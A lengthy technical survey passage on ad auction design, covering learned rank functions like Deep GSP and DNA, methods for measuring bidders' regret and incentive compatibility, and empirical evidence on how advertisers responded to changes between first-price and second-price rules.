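A classic bid reveals the most the advertiser will pay, so the auctioneer raises the reserve to that amount. This turns the auction into a first-price auction, and the advertiser bids below its value. With a target, the advertiser pays an average of $4 per sale whatever the reserve is, so the auctioneer can earn more only by bringing it more sales. A reserve would raise the price of cheap sales and leave less of the allowed cost for expensive ones, so the auctioneer does best without one.

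The $4 target is still a strategic choice, since it is half of what a sale is worth to the advertiser. If the advertiser reported its full value of $8, the auctioneer could set a reserve of about $7.75, let it win every sale at an average cost of $8, and leave it no profit. The result therefore explains why a suspicious advertiser might choose a target, but it doesn't show that the advertiser should report the highest average cost it would accept.

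Mehta and Perlroth extend the result to several buyers, if the auctioneer can set a separate reserve for each buyer and search. Because the result depends on what advertisers believe, even an honest auctioneer can benefit from offering targets to advertisers that don't trust it. The model covers a single interaction. Mehta and Perlroth, who work at Google, note that repeated dealings, experiments and outside audits can reduce the problem.

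### What this implies for a learned rank function

Designers of learned auctions usually test whether advertisers can gain by changing a bid. *EGA-V2* (2025), for example, defines truthfulness and regret in terms of each ad's bid. Even if that regret were zero, an advertiser could still gain by changing its target, as it can in a second-price auction.

The theorem showing that other truthful auctions also fail doesn't directly cover a min-max network like DNA. It assumes that only the ratios of bids matter, and a learned score can violate that assumption. Suppose one ad scores b + 3 and another scores 2b, where b is the ad's bid. If both bid $2, the first wins by 5 to 4, but if both bid $4, the second wins by 8 to 7. A learned score also treats ads with different features differently. So the theorem doesn't rule out a learned auction that rewards truthful targets, but nobody has proved that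 one exists.

Li and Tang's chain reaction probably carries over to auctions ranked by a neural network, because it requires only that one advertiser's bid affect another's price. This happens with critical prices whenever the ranking score depends on the bid. How strongly each change spreads would depend on the network, so a simulation would have to include the network to measure how often a stricter target helps.

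A learned auction also makes it harder to know how the software should bid. Multiplying every value by a common factor is optimal when each auction is truthful for utility maximizers, but Deep GSP's pricing shortcut and GSP with several slots both violate this condition. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) cites a result that GSP equilibria can lose almost all of the achievable value when bidders don't use a common factor. *GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (2026) and *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) define equilibria for GSP when auto-bidders have budgets or required returns. That work concerns ordinary GSP, where no network changes the ranking.

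The bidding software may not reach an equilibrium, although Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that it settles quickly after each change. Li and Tang prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium in second-price auctions is PPAD-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly in every market. The equilibrium also moves whenever the platform retrains its ranking model.

For targets, the argument for first prices seems to extend to a learned score. If each advertiser pays its own bid and its software uses the same factor in every auction, the factor equals the target. A higher target then raises the advertiser's bid in every auction and leaves its rivals' bids unchanged. As long as a higher bid never worsens an ad's place, the advertiser can't win less by reporting a higher target. It may still prefer to report a lower target to pay less.

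A reported budget can also affect the ranking directly. Deep GSP uses the advertiser's budget as an input to the network, and its monotonicity penalty applies only to the bid. An advertiser that reports half its true budget could therefore raise or lower its score even if its software placed the same bids. A platform could prevent this by leaving reported budgets and targets out of the network's inputs, so that they affect the ranking only through the bids.

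## Measuring how much a bidder could gain by misreporting

When a designer can't prove that truthful bidding is best, it can still measure how much an advertiser loses by it. The usual measure is regret, the most a bidder could have gained by a different bid with the other bids held fixed. Let u(b) be the utility that an advertiser with value v gets from bidding b against a given set of rival bids. Then

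regret = max over b of [ u(b) − u(v) ]

Regret can't be negative, because b = v is one of the options. If it is zero for every value and every set of rival bids, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

A platform can estimate regret by replaying old auctions with altered bids, which Wang and colleagues describe as a common way to test ad auctions:

1. The platform takes an auction from its logs and assumes that each logged bid equals the advertiser's value.
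2. It changes one advertiser's bid and reruns the auction with everything else the same.
3. It repeats this for many bids and records the advertiser's slot, price and utility each time.
4. It subtracts the utility at the logged bid from the highest utility it found, and averages the result over many advertisers and auctions.

In the example of Deep GSP's pricing shortcut, ad 1 bids its value of 10 and pays 9.54, although any bid above 8.89 would have won. In a replay, its regret would come out at about 0.65 per click. That is 6.5% of the ad's value but 141% of the 0.46 it gains by bidding truthfully, so a regret percentage is hard to interpret unless we know what it is a percentage of.

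A replay also lets the bidder choose its best lie after seeing the rivals' bids, which no real bidder can do. In the earlier first-price example, an advertiser with a value of $3 faces one rival, who is equally likely to bid anything from $0 to $4. A truthful bid earns nothing, and the best fixed bid earns 56 cents on average. If the advertiser knew the rival's bid each time, it could bid a cent more whenever winning was worthwhile and earn $1.12 on average. Ex post regret, which is calculated with this hindsight, is therefore twice the regret measured against the best fixed bid here.

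### Nudging every bid up and down

Finding a bidder's most profitable misreport can take a long search. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) introduced individual stage incentive compatibility (i-SIC), a measure that needs only two altered bids, one slightly higher and one slightly lower. Deng (2020) proves its main properties in *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments*.

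Let x(b) be the advertiser's chance of winning with bid b, and p(b) its expected payment. Define

û(b) = b·x(b) − p(b)

This is the utility the advertiser would have if b were its true value. For a small nudge α, such as 1%,

i-SIC = ( E[û((1 + α)v)] − E[û((1 − α)v)] ) / ( 2α · E[v·x(v)] )

where E is the average over the advertiser's values. As α shrinks, the numerator approaches 2α·E[v·û′(v)]. By the product rule, û′(v) = x(v) + v·x′(v) − p′(v), so

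i-SIC = 1 − E[ v·(p′(v) − v·x′(v)) ] / E[v·x(v)]

In a second-price auction for one slot, the payment rises at the rate p′(v) = v·x′(v), which is the condition for truthful bidding, so the second term is zero and i-SIC is 1. In a first-price auction, p(b) = b·x(b), so û is zero at every bid and i-SIC is 0. The table shows the calculation for the advertiser whose value is $3, using a nudge of 1%.

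| Winner pays | û at $2.97 | û at $3.03 | Difference | 2α·v·x(v) | i-SIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's bid | $1.1026 | $1.1476 | $0.045 | $0.045 | 1 |
| Own bid | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0.045 | 0 |

If a platform charges first prices in a fraction κ of auctions and second prices in the rest, i-SIC is 1 − κ.

An i-SIC below 1 means the advertiser would gain by lowering all its bids slightly. Lowering them by 1% raises its utility by about (1 − i-SIC) × 1% of the value of the clicks it wins. But Deng warns that i-SIC doesn't show how far to lower bids. It is 0 in every first-price auction, although the best bid there depends on the number of rivals.

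For ad 1 in the shortcut example, the price is proportional to the bid to the power 0.6. If the bid rises by 1%, the price rises by 0.6%. The ad wins at every bid close to 10, so

i-SIC = 1 − 0.6 × (9.54 / 10) ≈ 0.43

By this measure, the auction gives ad 1 about the same incentive to shade as one that charges first prices 57% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' trained network did much better. In auctions with one slot, its i-SIC ranged from 0.982 when trained for revenue and conversions to 0.994 when trained for five goals together. The trained multiplier hardly depended on the bid, whereas the multiplier in the hand-written score falls by 0.6% when the bid rises by 1%. At an i-SIC of 0.982, an advertiser that lowered all its bids by 1% would gain about 0.02% of the value of its clicks.

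The i-SIC result is stronger evidence about incentives than the average ratio of shortcut prices to exact prices. If every win were narrow, that ratio would be close to 1 even for the hand-written score, while i-SIC would be about 0.40. The revenue-trained network's i-SIC was 0.988, which rules out a link between bids and prices as strong as the hand-written score's for the average ad.

Individual ads could still have strong incentives to misreport that cancel out in the average. With a score of b^1.5, an ad that bids 9 and pays 2.67 has an i-SIC of about 1.15, because its price falls as its bid rises. An equally valuable ad with an i-SIC of 0.85 would bring the average back to 1. Zhang and colleagues say i-SIC lies between 0 and 1, but Deng proves the upper limit only for auctions in which overbidding never benefits the bidder, and the shortcut can reward overbidding.

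Testing only small bid changes can also miss a large gain from a bigger change. In the earlier GSP example with slots that get 200 and 199 clicks, the advertiser with a value of $10 gains $392 an hour by bidding $3. Changing its bid to $9.90 or $10.10 affects neither its slot nor its price, so i-SIC for this auction is exactly 1. Averaging over many auctions would detect part of the problem, because in some of them the small change would cross a rival's bid, but Zhang and colleagues' one-slot test could not detect it.

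For auctions with several slots, *Envy, Regret, and Social Welfare Loss* gives an upper bound on regret that can be computed without testing altered bids. The bound is the advertiser's envy, which is how much more it would gain from having another advertiser's slot at the price that advertiser pays. The paper shows that envy is at least as large as regret under many pricing rules, including GSP and VCG. In the example, the $10 advertiser's envy of the second slot is $392, the same as its regret. The method is less useful with a learned score, because different ads may need different bids to win the same slot.

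### DNA's test for value maximizers

Because they designed DNA for value maximizers, Liu and colleagues split regret into two parts:

- *Value regret* is the largest percentage increase in clicks that an advertiser could get from another bid, provided the price stays below its limit.
- *Payment regret* is the largest percentage cut in its price that it could get from another bid while keeping the same slot.

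They randomly selected 1,000 page requests from the test data, each with three ad slots. For every bidder, they tried 100 random bids between zero and twice its original bid, then averaged each bidder's largest gain across all bidders. For comparison, they did the same for an auction that ranks ads by the older weighted-sum score and charges winners their own bids.

| Training goal | Payment regret, DNA | Payment regret, first prices |
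|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.042% | 13.3% |
| Revenue and clicks | 0.059% | 21.6% |
| Revenue and conversions | 0.118% | 19.3% |
| Revenue and sales value | 0.028% | 16.4% |

Value regret was zero in all eight cases. This was guaranteed for first prices, because a bid high enough to win a better slot also costs more than the advertiser's limit. For DNA, the result means no trial bid won a better slot at an acceptable price.

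Payment regret was about 160 to 590 times smaller under DNA than under first prices. It should have been exactly zero if only the bid had changed, because the price formula doesn't use the winner's bid. The remainder probably comes from features that depend on the bid, which Liu and colleagues give as their reason for running the test. Its size suggests that these indirect effects were small for the typical ad on Taobao.

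The averages could hide a few larger gains. If three of the 3,000 winners in a thousand requests could cut their price by 40%, the average would still be only 0.04%. The trial bids were also spaced about 2% of the original bid apart on average, so the search could miss a saving available only in a narrower range.

Liu and colleagues took each logged bid as the most the advertiser was willing to pay, reasoning that the logs came from GSP auctions, in which value maximizers have no reason to bid below their values. If some advertisers were maximizing profit, their logged bids might be below their values, and the test would leave out their main reason to shade. In the example with 200 and 199 clicks, both parts of DNA's measure are zero for the advertiser that could gain by moving down.

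### Measuring incentives without the auction's code

An advertiser can't replay an auction on someone else's servers. Even a company that runs an auction may see only part of the process. For example, a demand-side platform (DSP), which buys ad space for many advertisers, may hold its own auction and then enter the winner in a publisher's auction.

Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, developed a method at Facebook that needs only the results of a bidder's own bids. It works in rounds, such as days:

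1. The bidder randomly divides the round's auctions into equal blocks.
2. It bids its true value in one block and a different trial bid in each of the others.
3. It records how often it won and how much it paid in each block, and calculates its average utility.
4. For the next round, it chooses the trial bids with the highest estimated utility plus a bonus for uncertainty.

The bonus works like the one for ads with little click data. Simplified slightly, it is

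2U · √( 2 ln t / N )

where N is the number of auctions in which the bidder has tried that bid, t is the number of rounds so far and U is the most it could gain or lose in one auction. If U is $1, the bonus after 100 rounds is about 6 cents for a bid tried in 10,000 auctions and 0.6 cents for one tried in a million. The bidder therefore spends most of its auctions on bids that look profitable or that it knows little about. In simulated GSP auctions, this gave better estimates than choosing trial bids at random or mostly repeating the best bid so far.

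The result is the regret relative to the best fixed bid, chosen without hindsight about rivals. An advertiser has an advantage over the platform because it may know its own value without inferring it from its bids. A DSP can use the same data to check many possible values at once, since the utility for any value v is v times the share of auctions won, minus the average payment. It can then look for the value at which misreporting would increase utility most, though this takes more data.

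Chance can make measured regret larger than actual regret. In a truthful auction, bids near the true value may earn almost the same, so whichever block happens to do best will seem better than the truthful one. The method also assumes that the auctions in every round come from the same distribution. A rank network that changes every 15 minutes or rivals that adjust their bids could violate this assumption.

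An advertiser that only wants to know whether an auction is truthful can run a simpler test. Deng has the advertiser multiply each bid at random by 1 − α, 1 or 1 + α. Let û₋, û₀ and û₊ be its average utilities in the three groups, calculated as if each submitted bid were its value. Let w be the average value of what it wins in the middle group, counting losses as zero. In a truthful auction,

(û₀ − û₋)/α ≤ w ≤ (û₊ − û₀)/α

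Under Myerson's conditions, û rises at a rate equal to the chance of winning, which never falls as the bid rises. For the advertiser with a value of $3 and a nudge of 10%, the three numbers under second prices are 2.14, 2.25 and 2.36, which are in the right order. Under first prices they are 0, 2.25 and 0, so first pricing fails the test.

Deng tried this on more than 20 million records of one large advertiser's auctions on Google's ad exchange, using the real bids to simulate different pricing rules. Changing bids by 1% was enough to detect a pricing rule that put a weight of 40% or more on the winner's own bid and the rest on the runner-up's. Changes of 1% were too small to detect a weight of 20%, but changes of 5% were enough. A smaller advertiser would need larger changes or more time.

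Detecting whether past bids affect later auctions takes a longer experiment. The advertiser divides its auctions into groups, for example by website and type of device, and scales all its bids in each group up or down by a random percentage for one day. It then bids truthfully and checks whether the groups with higher bids do worse on later days. When Deng simulated reserve prices learned from the first day's bids, the experiment detected them with bid changes of up to 20% or 30% under every pricing rule except pure first prices, where the advertiser's truthful utility was zero with or without the reserves. The experiment reduced the advertiser's utility that day by about 3% with changes of up to 20%, and by 7% to 8% with changes of up to 30%.

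The advertiser's groups have to match the seller's. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (Deng, 2018), which presented an earlier design for such tests, showed that the results are otherwise inconclusive. This would be a problem with a learned rank function because a single network scores all the ads. Higher bids in one group could change prices in the others, and the comparison between groups would then understate the effect.

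### Why low regret may reflect a weak search

The gain from any lie that a search finds is a lower limit on regret. If the search misses the best lie, the auction looks more truthful than it is. This has happened with neural networks that auction several items at once.

RegretNet is the multi-item network from *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, and its training pushes the average ex post regret towards zero. To estimate regret, a search starts from random false bids and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that raises the bidder's utility:

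b ← b + γ · (slope of utility at b)

Here b is a list with one bid per item, and γ controls the step size. The search keeps the best misreport it finds across all the starting points.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared RegretNet with two later networks, ALGnet and RegretFormer. Each network came with its own search settings. RegretNet's search used 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps, ALGnet's used 300 starting points and 300 steps, and RegretFormer's used one starting point and 1,000 steps. γ was 0.001 for ALGnet and 0.1 for the other two. The paper tested each network's auction with all three searches, for three bidders and ten items.

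| Auction | RegretNet's search | ALGnet's search | RegretFormer's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0048 | 0.0016 | 0.0039 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0106 | 0.1440 | 0.0052 |

RegretFormer's regret was 0.0052 when measured with its own search for profitable misreports and 0.144 with ALGnet's, 28 times as high. But ALGnet's search found the least regret in the other two auctions, so no search was the strictest for all three. Small steps may find misreports that large steps skip, but 300 small steps may be too few to reach the best misreport if it is far from the starting point.

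More computation helps detect gains from misreporting, but it can take a long time. With 300 starting points, ALGnet's measured regret rose from 0.0001 after 100 steps to 0.0047 after 2,000. The most thorough search took 217 hours for five bidders and ten items.

You et al. propose choosing the starting points more carefully. Their method finds the best lie for each item separately, keeping the bids for the other items truthful, and then starts the search from these lies and combinations of them. For five bidders and ten items, it took 1.2 hours to find the same regret as the 217-hour search. For two bidders and two items, where they could compute the true regret, it found a regret of 0.00071, and the true value was 0.00072.

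In a shorter version of the work, You and colleagues used this method to re-examine the three networks. With three bidders and ten items, RegretNet's regret stayed at 0.0016, ALGnet's tripled to 0.0047, and RegretFormer's rose to 0.366, about 70 times the original figure. RegretFormer also earned the most revenue, 6.18 compared with about 5.5 for the other two. You and colleagues suggest that this advantage came from undetected violations. The revenue figures assume truthful bids, but bidders with so much to gain from lying would be unlikely to bid truthfully.

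The search is hard because the number of possible misreports grows exponentially with the number of items. With 1,000 possible bids per item, a bidder has a million options for two items and 10³⁰ for ten. In DNA or Deep GSP, an advertiser submits only one number for its ad, so a platform can try every cent from $0 to $10 with about 1,000 reruns and doesn't need to use gradients. In Deep GSP, changing an ad's bid doesn't affect the other ads' scores, so each trial requires rescoring only that ad.

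DNA's low regret is therefore much less likely than RegretFormer's to result from a poor search. A grid can still miss a gain that exists only between two of its points, but a finer grid makes this less likely. Searching becomes hard again when bidding software plans across auctions. If the software can set a different bid multiplier for each of ten kinds of shopper, and today's bids affect tomorrow's prices, it has to choose all ten multipliers together.

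### What a replay holds fixed

Even a perfect search gives the wrong regret if the assumed values are wrong. The advertiser in the earlier example values a click at $3 and bids $1.50 in a first-price auction. An analyst who treats $1.50 as its value would conclude that it could gain 14 cents on average by bidding 75 cents. But $1.50 is already its best bid, and the true regret of bidding $3 is 56 cents, four times the estimate. Treating logged bids as values can therefore understate the incentive to shade when advertisers are already shading.

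A replay also keeps the rivals' bids fixed. This is the right way to test whether a single auction is truthful, but an advertiser cares about its results after rivals respond. In Li and Tang's simulations with auto-bidders, some advertisers won more after setting a stricter target because their rivals' software changed its bids in response. Those were second-price auctions, where the regret in each individual auction is zero.

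Finally, a replay with a fixed network leaves out any gain from influencing the next version of the network. For learned reserve prices, Deng extends i-SIC to include this kind of gain by adding the effect of today's nudge on the advertiser's utility in the next period. Deng, Lahaie and colleagues (2021), in *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing*, prove a simple formula for reserves that rise and fall in proportion to past bids:

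dynamic i-SIC = 1 − (revenue due to the reserve) / (value of the ads won before the reserve applied)

In the earlier example of a lone advertiser, the best reserve earns 25 cents per auction. Without a reserve, the advertiser wins every auction and gets ads worth 50 cents on average. The dynamic i-SIC is therefore 0.5, although each auction on its own scores 1. Deng simulated second-price auctions with real bids from Google's ad exchange and found that revenue-maximizing reserves based on the previous day's bids lowered the measure from 1.0 to 0.8. Charging first prices in a fifth of the auctions would have lowered it by the same amount.

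A platform could do something similar for a rank network by raising and lowering one advertiser's bids in the training logs, retraining the network on each version, and comparing the advertiser's utility in the auctions that follow. The bid changes would probably have to be much larger than 1%, because two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different networks, and the effect of one advertiser's bids could easily be smaller than that difference.

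## How advertisers have responded to new auction rules

Researchers need real bids from before and after a rule change to see how advertisers respond, because replaying old auctions can't show this. The most detailed records come from changes that didn't involve a neural network, mostly switches between first-price and second-price auctions. In these records, advertisers do adjust their bids, but often slowly and sometimes by too little.

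### Bid cycles on Overture

Overture charged each advertiser the amount it bid, and in theory bids never settle under this rule. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) tests whether this happened in practice, using every bid on 1,000 of Overture's top keywords from 15 June 2002 to 14 June 2003.

On a typical keyword, two advertisers outbid each other a cent at a time until one reached its maximum. That advertiser then cut its bid to a cent above the third-highest bid, its rival followed it down, and the climb began again. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords and most periods. Some advertisers apparently used Overture's bidding software, which raised a bid whenever a higher place was affordable and lowered it whenever a smaller bid would keep the same place.

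These cycles can cost a search engine a lot of money. Suppose there is one slot, the runner-up values a click at V, and the minimum bid is ε. If the price spends equal time at every step between ε and V, its average is

(V + ε)/2

When V is 60 cents and ε is 5 cents, the search engine earns an average of 32.5 cents per click, compared with the 60 cents it would earn in a second-price auction with truthful bids.

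Overture's markets had more slots and more bidders, so Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what a VCG auction would have earned from the same advertisers. They took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value for that week and assumed it would bid this value under VCG. They also assumed an ad in second place gets 77.7% as many clicks as one in first place. For keywords averaging at least ten bidders, VCG would have raised revenue by about 7%. But across all keywords, VCG revenue would have averaged 66% of what Overture earned.

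VCG earns little when few advertisers compete, because it charges each one only for the value that the others lose. For example, if two advertisers fill two slots and the lower slot gets 77.7% as many clicks as the upper one, the advertiser in the lower slot pays nothing. If that advertiser values a click at 60 cents, the other pays 60 × (1 − 0.777), or about 13 cents per click. The estimates are probably too low for both groups of keywords, since an advertiser's highest bid may be less than its value. Edelman and Ostrovsky consider the popular keywords more relevant because the number of bidders on valuable keywords was growing.

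### Strategic bidding under second prices

By 2005, Google and Yahoo both used second-price rules. Edelman and Ostrovsky no longer had access to the bids, so they recorded which ad came first for ten search terms, about every seven minutes, from 23 March to 4 April. If advertisers bid their values, the top ad should rarely change. But on both search engines, half of all stays at the top lasted 14 minutes or less. For "arthritis" on Google, one advertiser repeatedly regained first place within about seven minutes of losing it, probably using software. The top ad changed much less often for other keywords. For "car rent" on Yahoo, the same company stayed on top throughout the two weeks.

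Rankings are only indirect evidence about bids, because an ad can lose first place without a change in bids if its advertiser's budget runs out or, on Google, if its estimated click rate changes. Edelman and Ostrovsky acknowledge that technical issues might explain some of the changes, although they consider strategic bidding more likely.

Zhang and Feng (2011) studied bid data from two search engines in *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*. One dataset covered a single keyword on Overture throughout 2002, with 1,800 bid changes by 49 advertisers. The other covered a keyword on Baidu, China's largest search engine, from 27 April to 19 July 2009. Baidu used second prices and ranked ads by the bid and a quality score. Bids rose and collapsed in cycles on both sites. The median time between bids was about 1.6 hours on Overture and one hour on Baidu.

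Zhang and Feng attribute the bidding cycles under second-price rules to a tactic called bid jamming. Suppose one advertiser bids $5 for the top slot, and another bids $3 and pays the minimum price for the slot below. If the lower advertiser raises its bid to $4, its own price stays the same, but its rival pays $1 more per click. The lower advertiser may hope to use up its rival's budget and then take the top slot cheaply. If the top slot is no longer worth its price to the upper advertiser, that advertiser drops its bid to the minimum, and the two start outbidding each other again.

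In Zhang and Feng's model, these cycles occur when the advertisers have similar values and the slots get quite different numbers of clicks. An advertiser with a much higher value would bid enough to keep the top slot. If the slots got the same number of clicks, nobody would compete for the higher one.

The proofs about truthful bidding assume that advertisers don't care what their rivals pay, so they leave out the motive for bid jamming, which is bidding just below a rival to raise the rival's price. A learned score probably makes bid jamming harder, since an advertiser can't easily work out which bid would put it just below a rival, but bidding software could still find that bid by trial and error. The evidence for the tactic is limited. Zhang and Feng had data for only one keyword from each search engine, and they don't treat their estimates as proof of their model.

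### When ad exchanges switched to first prices

Display advertising provides a larger test. According to *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020), the market shifted dramatically between 2018 and 2019, and by 2020 almost all major display ad exchanges had moved from second-price to first-price auctions. An advertiser that maximizes profit should respond by shading its bids.

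In theory, when an auction starts charging the winner its own bid instead of the runner-up's, the average price stays the same if bidders are alike, have independent values and all lower their bids by the right amount. If nobody changes their bid, the average price rises. With n bidders whose values are evenly spread from zero, the increase is 1/(n − 1), which is 50% with three bidders and 20% with six.

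Goke and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, studied the exchange Xandr, where publishers switched auction formats at different times. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the price change at publishers that switched with the price change at publishers that had not. For example, if the price rises from $1.00 to $1.50 at publishers that switched and from $1.00 to $1.10 at the others, the estimated effect is 40 cents. Without the comparison group, a general rise in ad prices would look like an effect of the new format.

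Goke and colleagues found that the price per ad sold jumped considerably right after a switch, which suggests that many bidders at first shaded too little or not at all. In a 2022 version of the study, prices generally returned to their earlier level after about 60 days. Goke and colleagues concluded that bidders had gradually learned to shade, but they could not check this directly because they had daily prices for each publisher and bidder, not the bids in individual auctions.

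*Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023) uses individual bids from another exchange, which switched in early 2019. The study first compares one large American website on that exchange with foreign sites that had not yet switched. Prices and revenue rose after the switch and returned to normal about five weeks later, much as on Xandr. The study then examines 19 million bids for 11 ads from four large demand-side platforms (DSPs), covering one month before the switch to three months after it. Each comparison involves the same bidder, ad and place on the page.

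Bids for these ads fell by only about 5% on average after the switch, while the average price paid rose by about 35%. But a price rise doesn't prove that a bidder shaded too little, because its rivals may also have changed their bids. Alcobendas and Zeithammer therefore asked how valuable an ad space would have to be to justify each bid. Let x be its value, b the bid and G(b) the chance of winning with that bid. If the bidder is right to prefer b to a bid that is lower by s, then

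G(b)·(x − b) > G(b − s)·(x − b + s)

Rearranging gives a lower limit on the value:

x > b + s · G(b − s) / (G(b) − G(b − s))

Suppose a bid of 50 cents per thousand views wins 10% of first-price auctions, and a bid of 40 cents would win 6%. Bidding 50 cents is better than bidding 40 only if a thousand views are worth more than 50 + 10 × 6/4 = 65 cents to the bidder. If the bidder used to bid 55 cents in second-price auctions, where it had no reason to bid less than the views were worth to it, it is now bidding too much. With a value of 55 cents, it gains an average of 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 cents by bidding 50 cents, and would gain 0.06 × 15 = 0.9 cents by bidding 40.

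Alcobendas and Zeithammer calculated the highest such limit for each bid and compared it with the bidder's average bid for the same ad before the switch. The limits were about 30% higher on average, so the DSPs were bidding as if the ad space had become at least 30% more valuable. The gap didn't shrink over time, with the average limit at 131% of the earlier bids one week after the switch and 133% after twelve weeks. After three months, the DSPs were still shading their bids too little for about three quarters of the ads.

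The earlier bids varied from week to week, so Alcobendas and Zeithammer repeated the comparison using each ad's highest weekly average before the switch, which makes excessive bids harder to detect. Bids for five of the 11 ads still exceeded the benchmark by at least 10% throughout the three months, and bids for two more did so in over half of the weeks.

The DSPs don't divide neatly into skilled and unskilled bidders. One DSP cut its bids for one ad by about 30% and raised its bids for another by 24% in the first month. Each of the three DSPs with more than one ad in the data consistently shaded its bids too little for at least one of them.

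Alcobendas and Zeithammer considered several other explanations for why later bids looked too high. Ad values could have risen with the season, but after the first week bids rose by an average of only 0.028% of their earlier level per day. A bidder might also bid more because it expects future ad space to be expensive. Such a bidder should buy less overall, but these DSPs won more than twice as many auctions in the first two months after the switch as before it. They couldn't rule out that the DSPs gave too little attention to their long-running ads.

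The analysis assumes that bidders maximize profit. A value maximizer with a fixed price limit in each auction has no reason to lower its bid under first prices, because a lower bid wins fewer views. Its bids would look shaded too little even though they served its goal. The sample also favours ads that ran for months and attracted many bids, and most ads don't run that long.

The study still casts doubt on the idea that prices recovered because everyone learned to shade their bids. Prices on the website returned to normal within about five weeks, while bids for most of these 11 ads remained too high for three months. Other bidders may have adjusted more, or advertisers may have shaded bids only for their newer ads or moved their spending elsewhere. A stable average price therefore doesn't show that individual advertisers have adapted to a new rule.

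An early rise in prices does not guarantee that the platform will earn more in the long run. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* notes that some exchanges reported significant revenue losses after moving to first-price auctions.

### Software that shades bids

DSPs began to offer automatic shading in 2017, according to Digiday's *Bid shading is losing favor with wary advertisers*. The software typically aims for a price between the advertiser's full bid and the likely second price.

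The method in *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* estimates the chance of winning at each possible bid and picks the bid with the highest expected profit. Suppose a thousand views are worth $10 to an advertiser, and the software makes these estimates:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 40% | $2.00 |
| $6 | 55% | $2.20 |
| $7 | 62% | $1.86 |
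| $10 | 80% | $0 |

Some advertisers use software that shades their bids, meaning it bids less than an ad view is worth to them. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* reports that, in live use, shading in general reduced the price per view to about 55% of the unshaded price. The paper's own shading method earned advertisers 7% more profit than bidding the most likely winning price.

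A DSP can overestimate its chance of winning if it relies on how often its past bids won. For example, it may have bid $5 mainly for ad space that its rivals didn't want either. If it now bids $5 for more attractive space, it will win less often than before. Alcobendas and Zeithammer found this problem in their data, where rivals' bids tended to rise and fall with the bidder's own. Software that ignores the problem will shade bids too much. To avoid this, a DSP has to keep trying different bids for similar ad space.

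Shading software probably makes the market react faster to new rules than it did in 2019, but Digiday reports that some experienced advertisers have started to question whether shading is legitimate. Advertisers can't easily check the savings because they can't see what they would have paid without the software.

### Training on bids from the old auction

Zhang and colleagues trained Deep GSP, and Liu and colleagues trained DNA, on logs from the same day of Taobao's GSP auctions, so both learned auctions were trained on bids made under different rules. When DNA's ranking differs from the logged one, training recalculates the prices but keeps the logged bids. Both systems therefore learn which ranking would work best if no advertiser reacted to it.

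In Deep GSP's example with three ads, the hand-written score raises revenue from 0.87 to 1.33 and ad 1's price from 4.80 to 9.54, provided that no advertiser changes their bid.

Suppose ad 1's advertiser maximizes profit. In this example an ad gets the same click rate in either slot, so the advertiser can bid 8.10, move to the second slot and pay 8.09. Total revenue then falls to about 1.18, which removes nearly a third of the predicted gain.

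An advertiser with a limit on its average cost per click may react more strongly. If the limit is 5, its software could bid 10 when the price was 4.80, but not when the price is 9.54. If the software cuts the bid to 5, ad 1 drops out and the platform shows ads 3 and 2. Total revenue is then about 0.77, less than under ordinary GSP, although the combined click rate rises to 0.5.

| Ad 1's bid | Ads shown, in order | Revenue | Combined click rate |
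|---|---|---|---|
| 10 under GSP | 1, 2 | 0.87 | 0.3 |
| 10 under the new score | 1, 3 | 1.33 | 0.4 |
| 8.10 under the new score | 3, 1 | 1.18 | 0.4 |
| 5 under the new score | 3, 2 | 0.77 | 0.5 |

If advertisers are value maximizers, as Liu and colleagues assume, they should bid their price limits under both GSP and DNA. If those limits stayed fixed, bids under GSP would be a good guide to bids under DNA. But on Taobao, bidding software calculates the limit for each page view from the campaign's current status. If a new ranking changes how fast a campaign spends its budget, the limits will change, and so will the bids, even if every advertiser bids truthfully.

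Deep GSP also learns from live auctions. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the scores in a separate part of the traffic and observe the results. This helps the network learn how shoppers respond to different rankings, but it reveals much less about how advertisers would respond if one of those rankings applied to all traffic.

### What small live tests can miss

An A/B test randomly assigns some traffic to a new auction and compares the results with those from the remaining traffic. The test of Deep GSP covered 1% of Taobao's traffic for one day. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network for all five of their goals at once, revenue rose by 1.8%, the click-through rate by 6.2% and the value of goods sold by 3.7%. Liu and colleagues' main test of DNA also used 1% of traffic but ran for about two weeks.

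These tests are good evidence of how shoppers respond to a new ranking, because each shopper in the test sees it and can react immediately. They are much weaker evidence about advertisers, because an advertiser usually sets one bid or target for all its traffic and has almost no reason to change it when only 1% of its auctions are affected.

An extreme change of rules makes this easy to calculate. Take the earlier advertiser that values a click at $3 and faces a rival equally likely to bid anything from $0 to $4. Suppose the platform normally charges second prices and tests first prices in a fraction ε of auctions, and the advertiser must use the same bid in both. Its best bid is

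b = 3/(1 + ε)

| Share of auctions with first prices | Best bid | Average payment under second prices | Average payment under first prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.00 | $1.13 | none |
| 1% | $2.97 | $1.10 | $2.21 |
| 100% | $1.50 | none | $0.56 |

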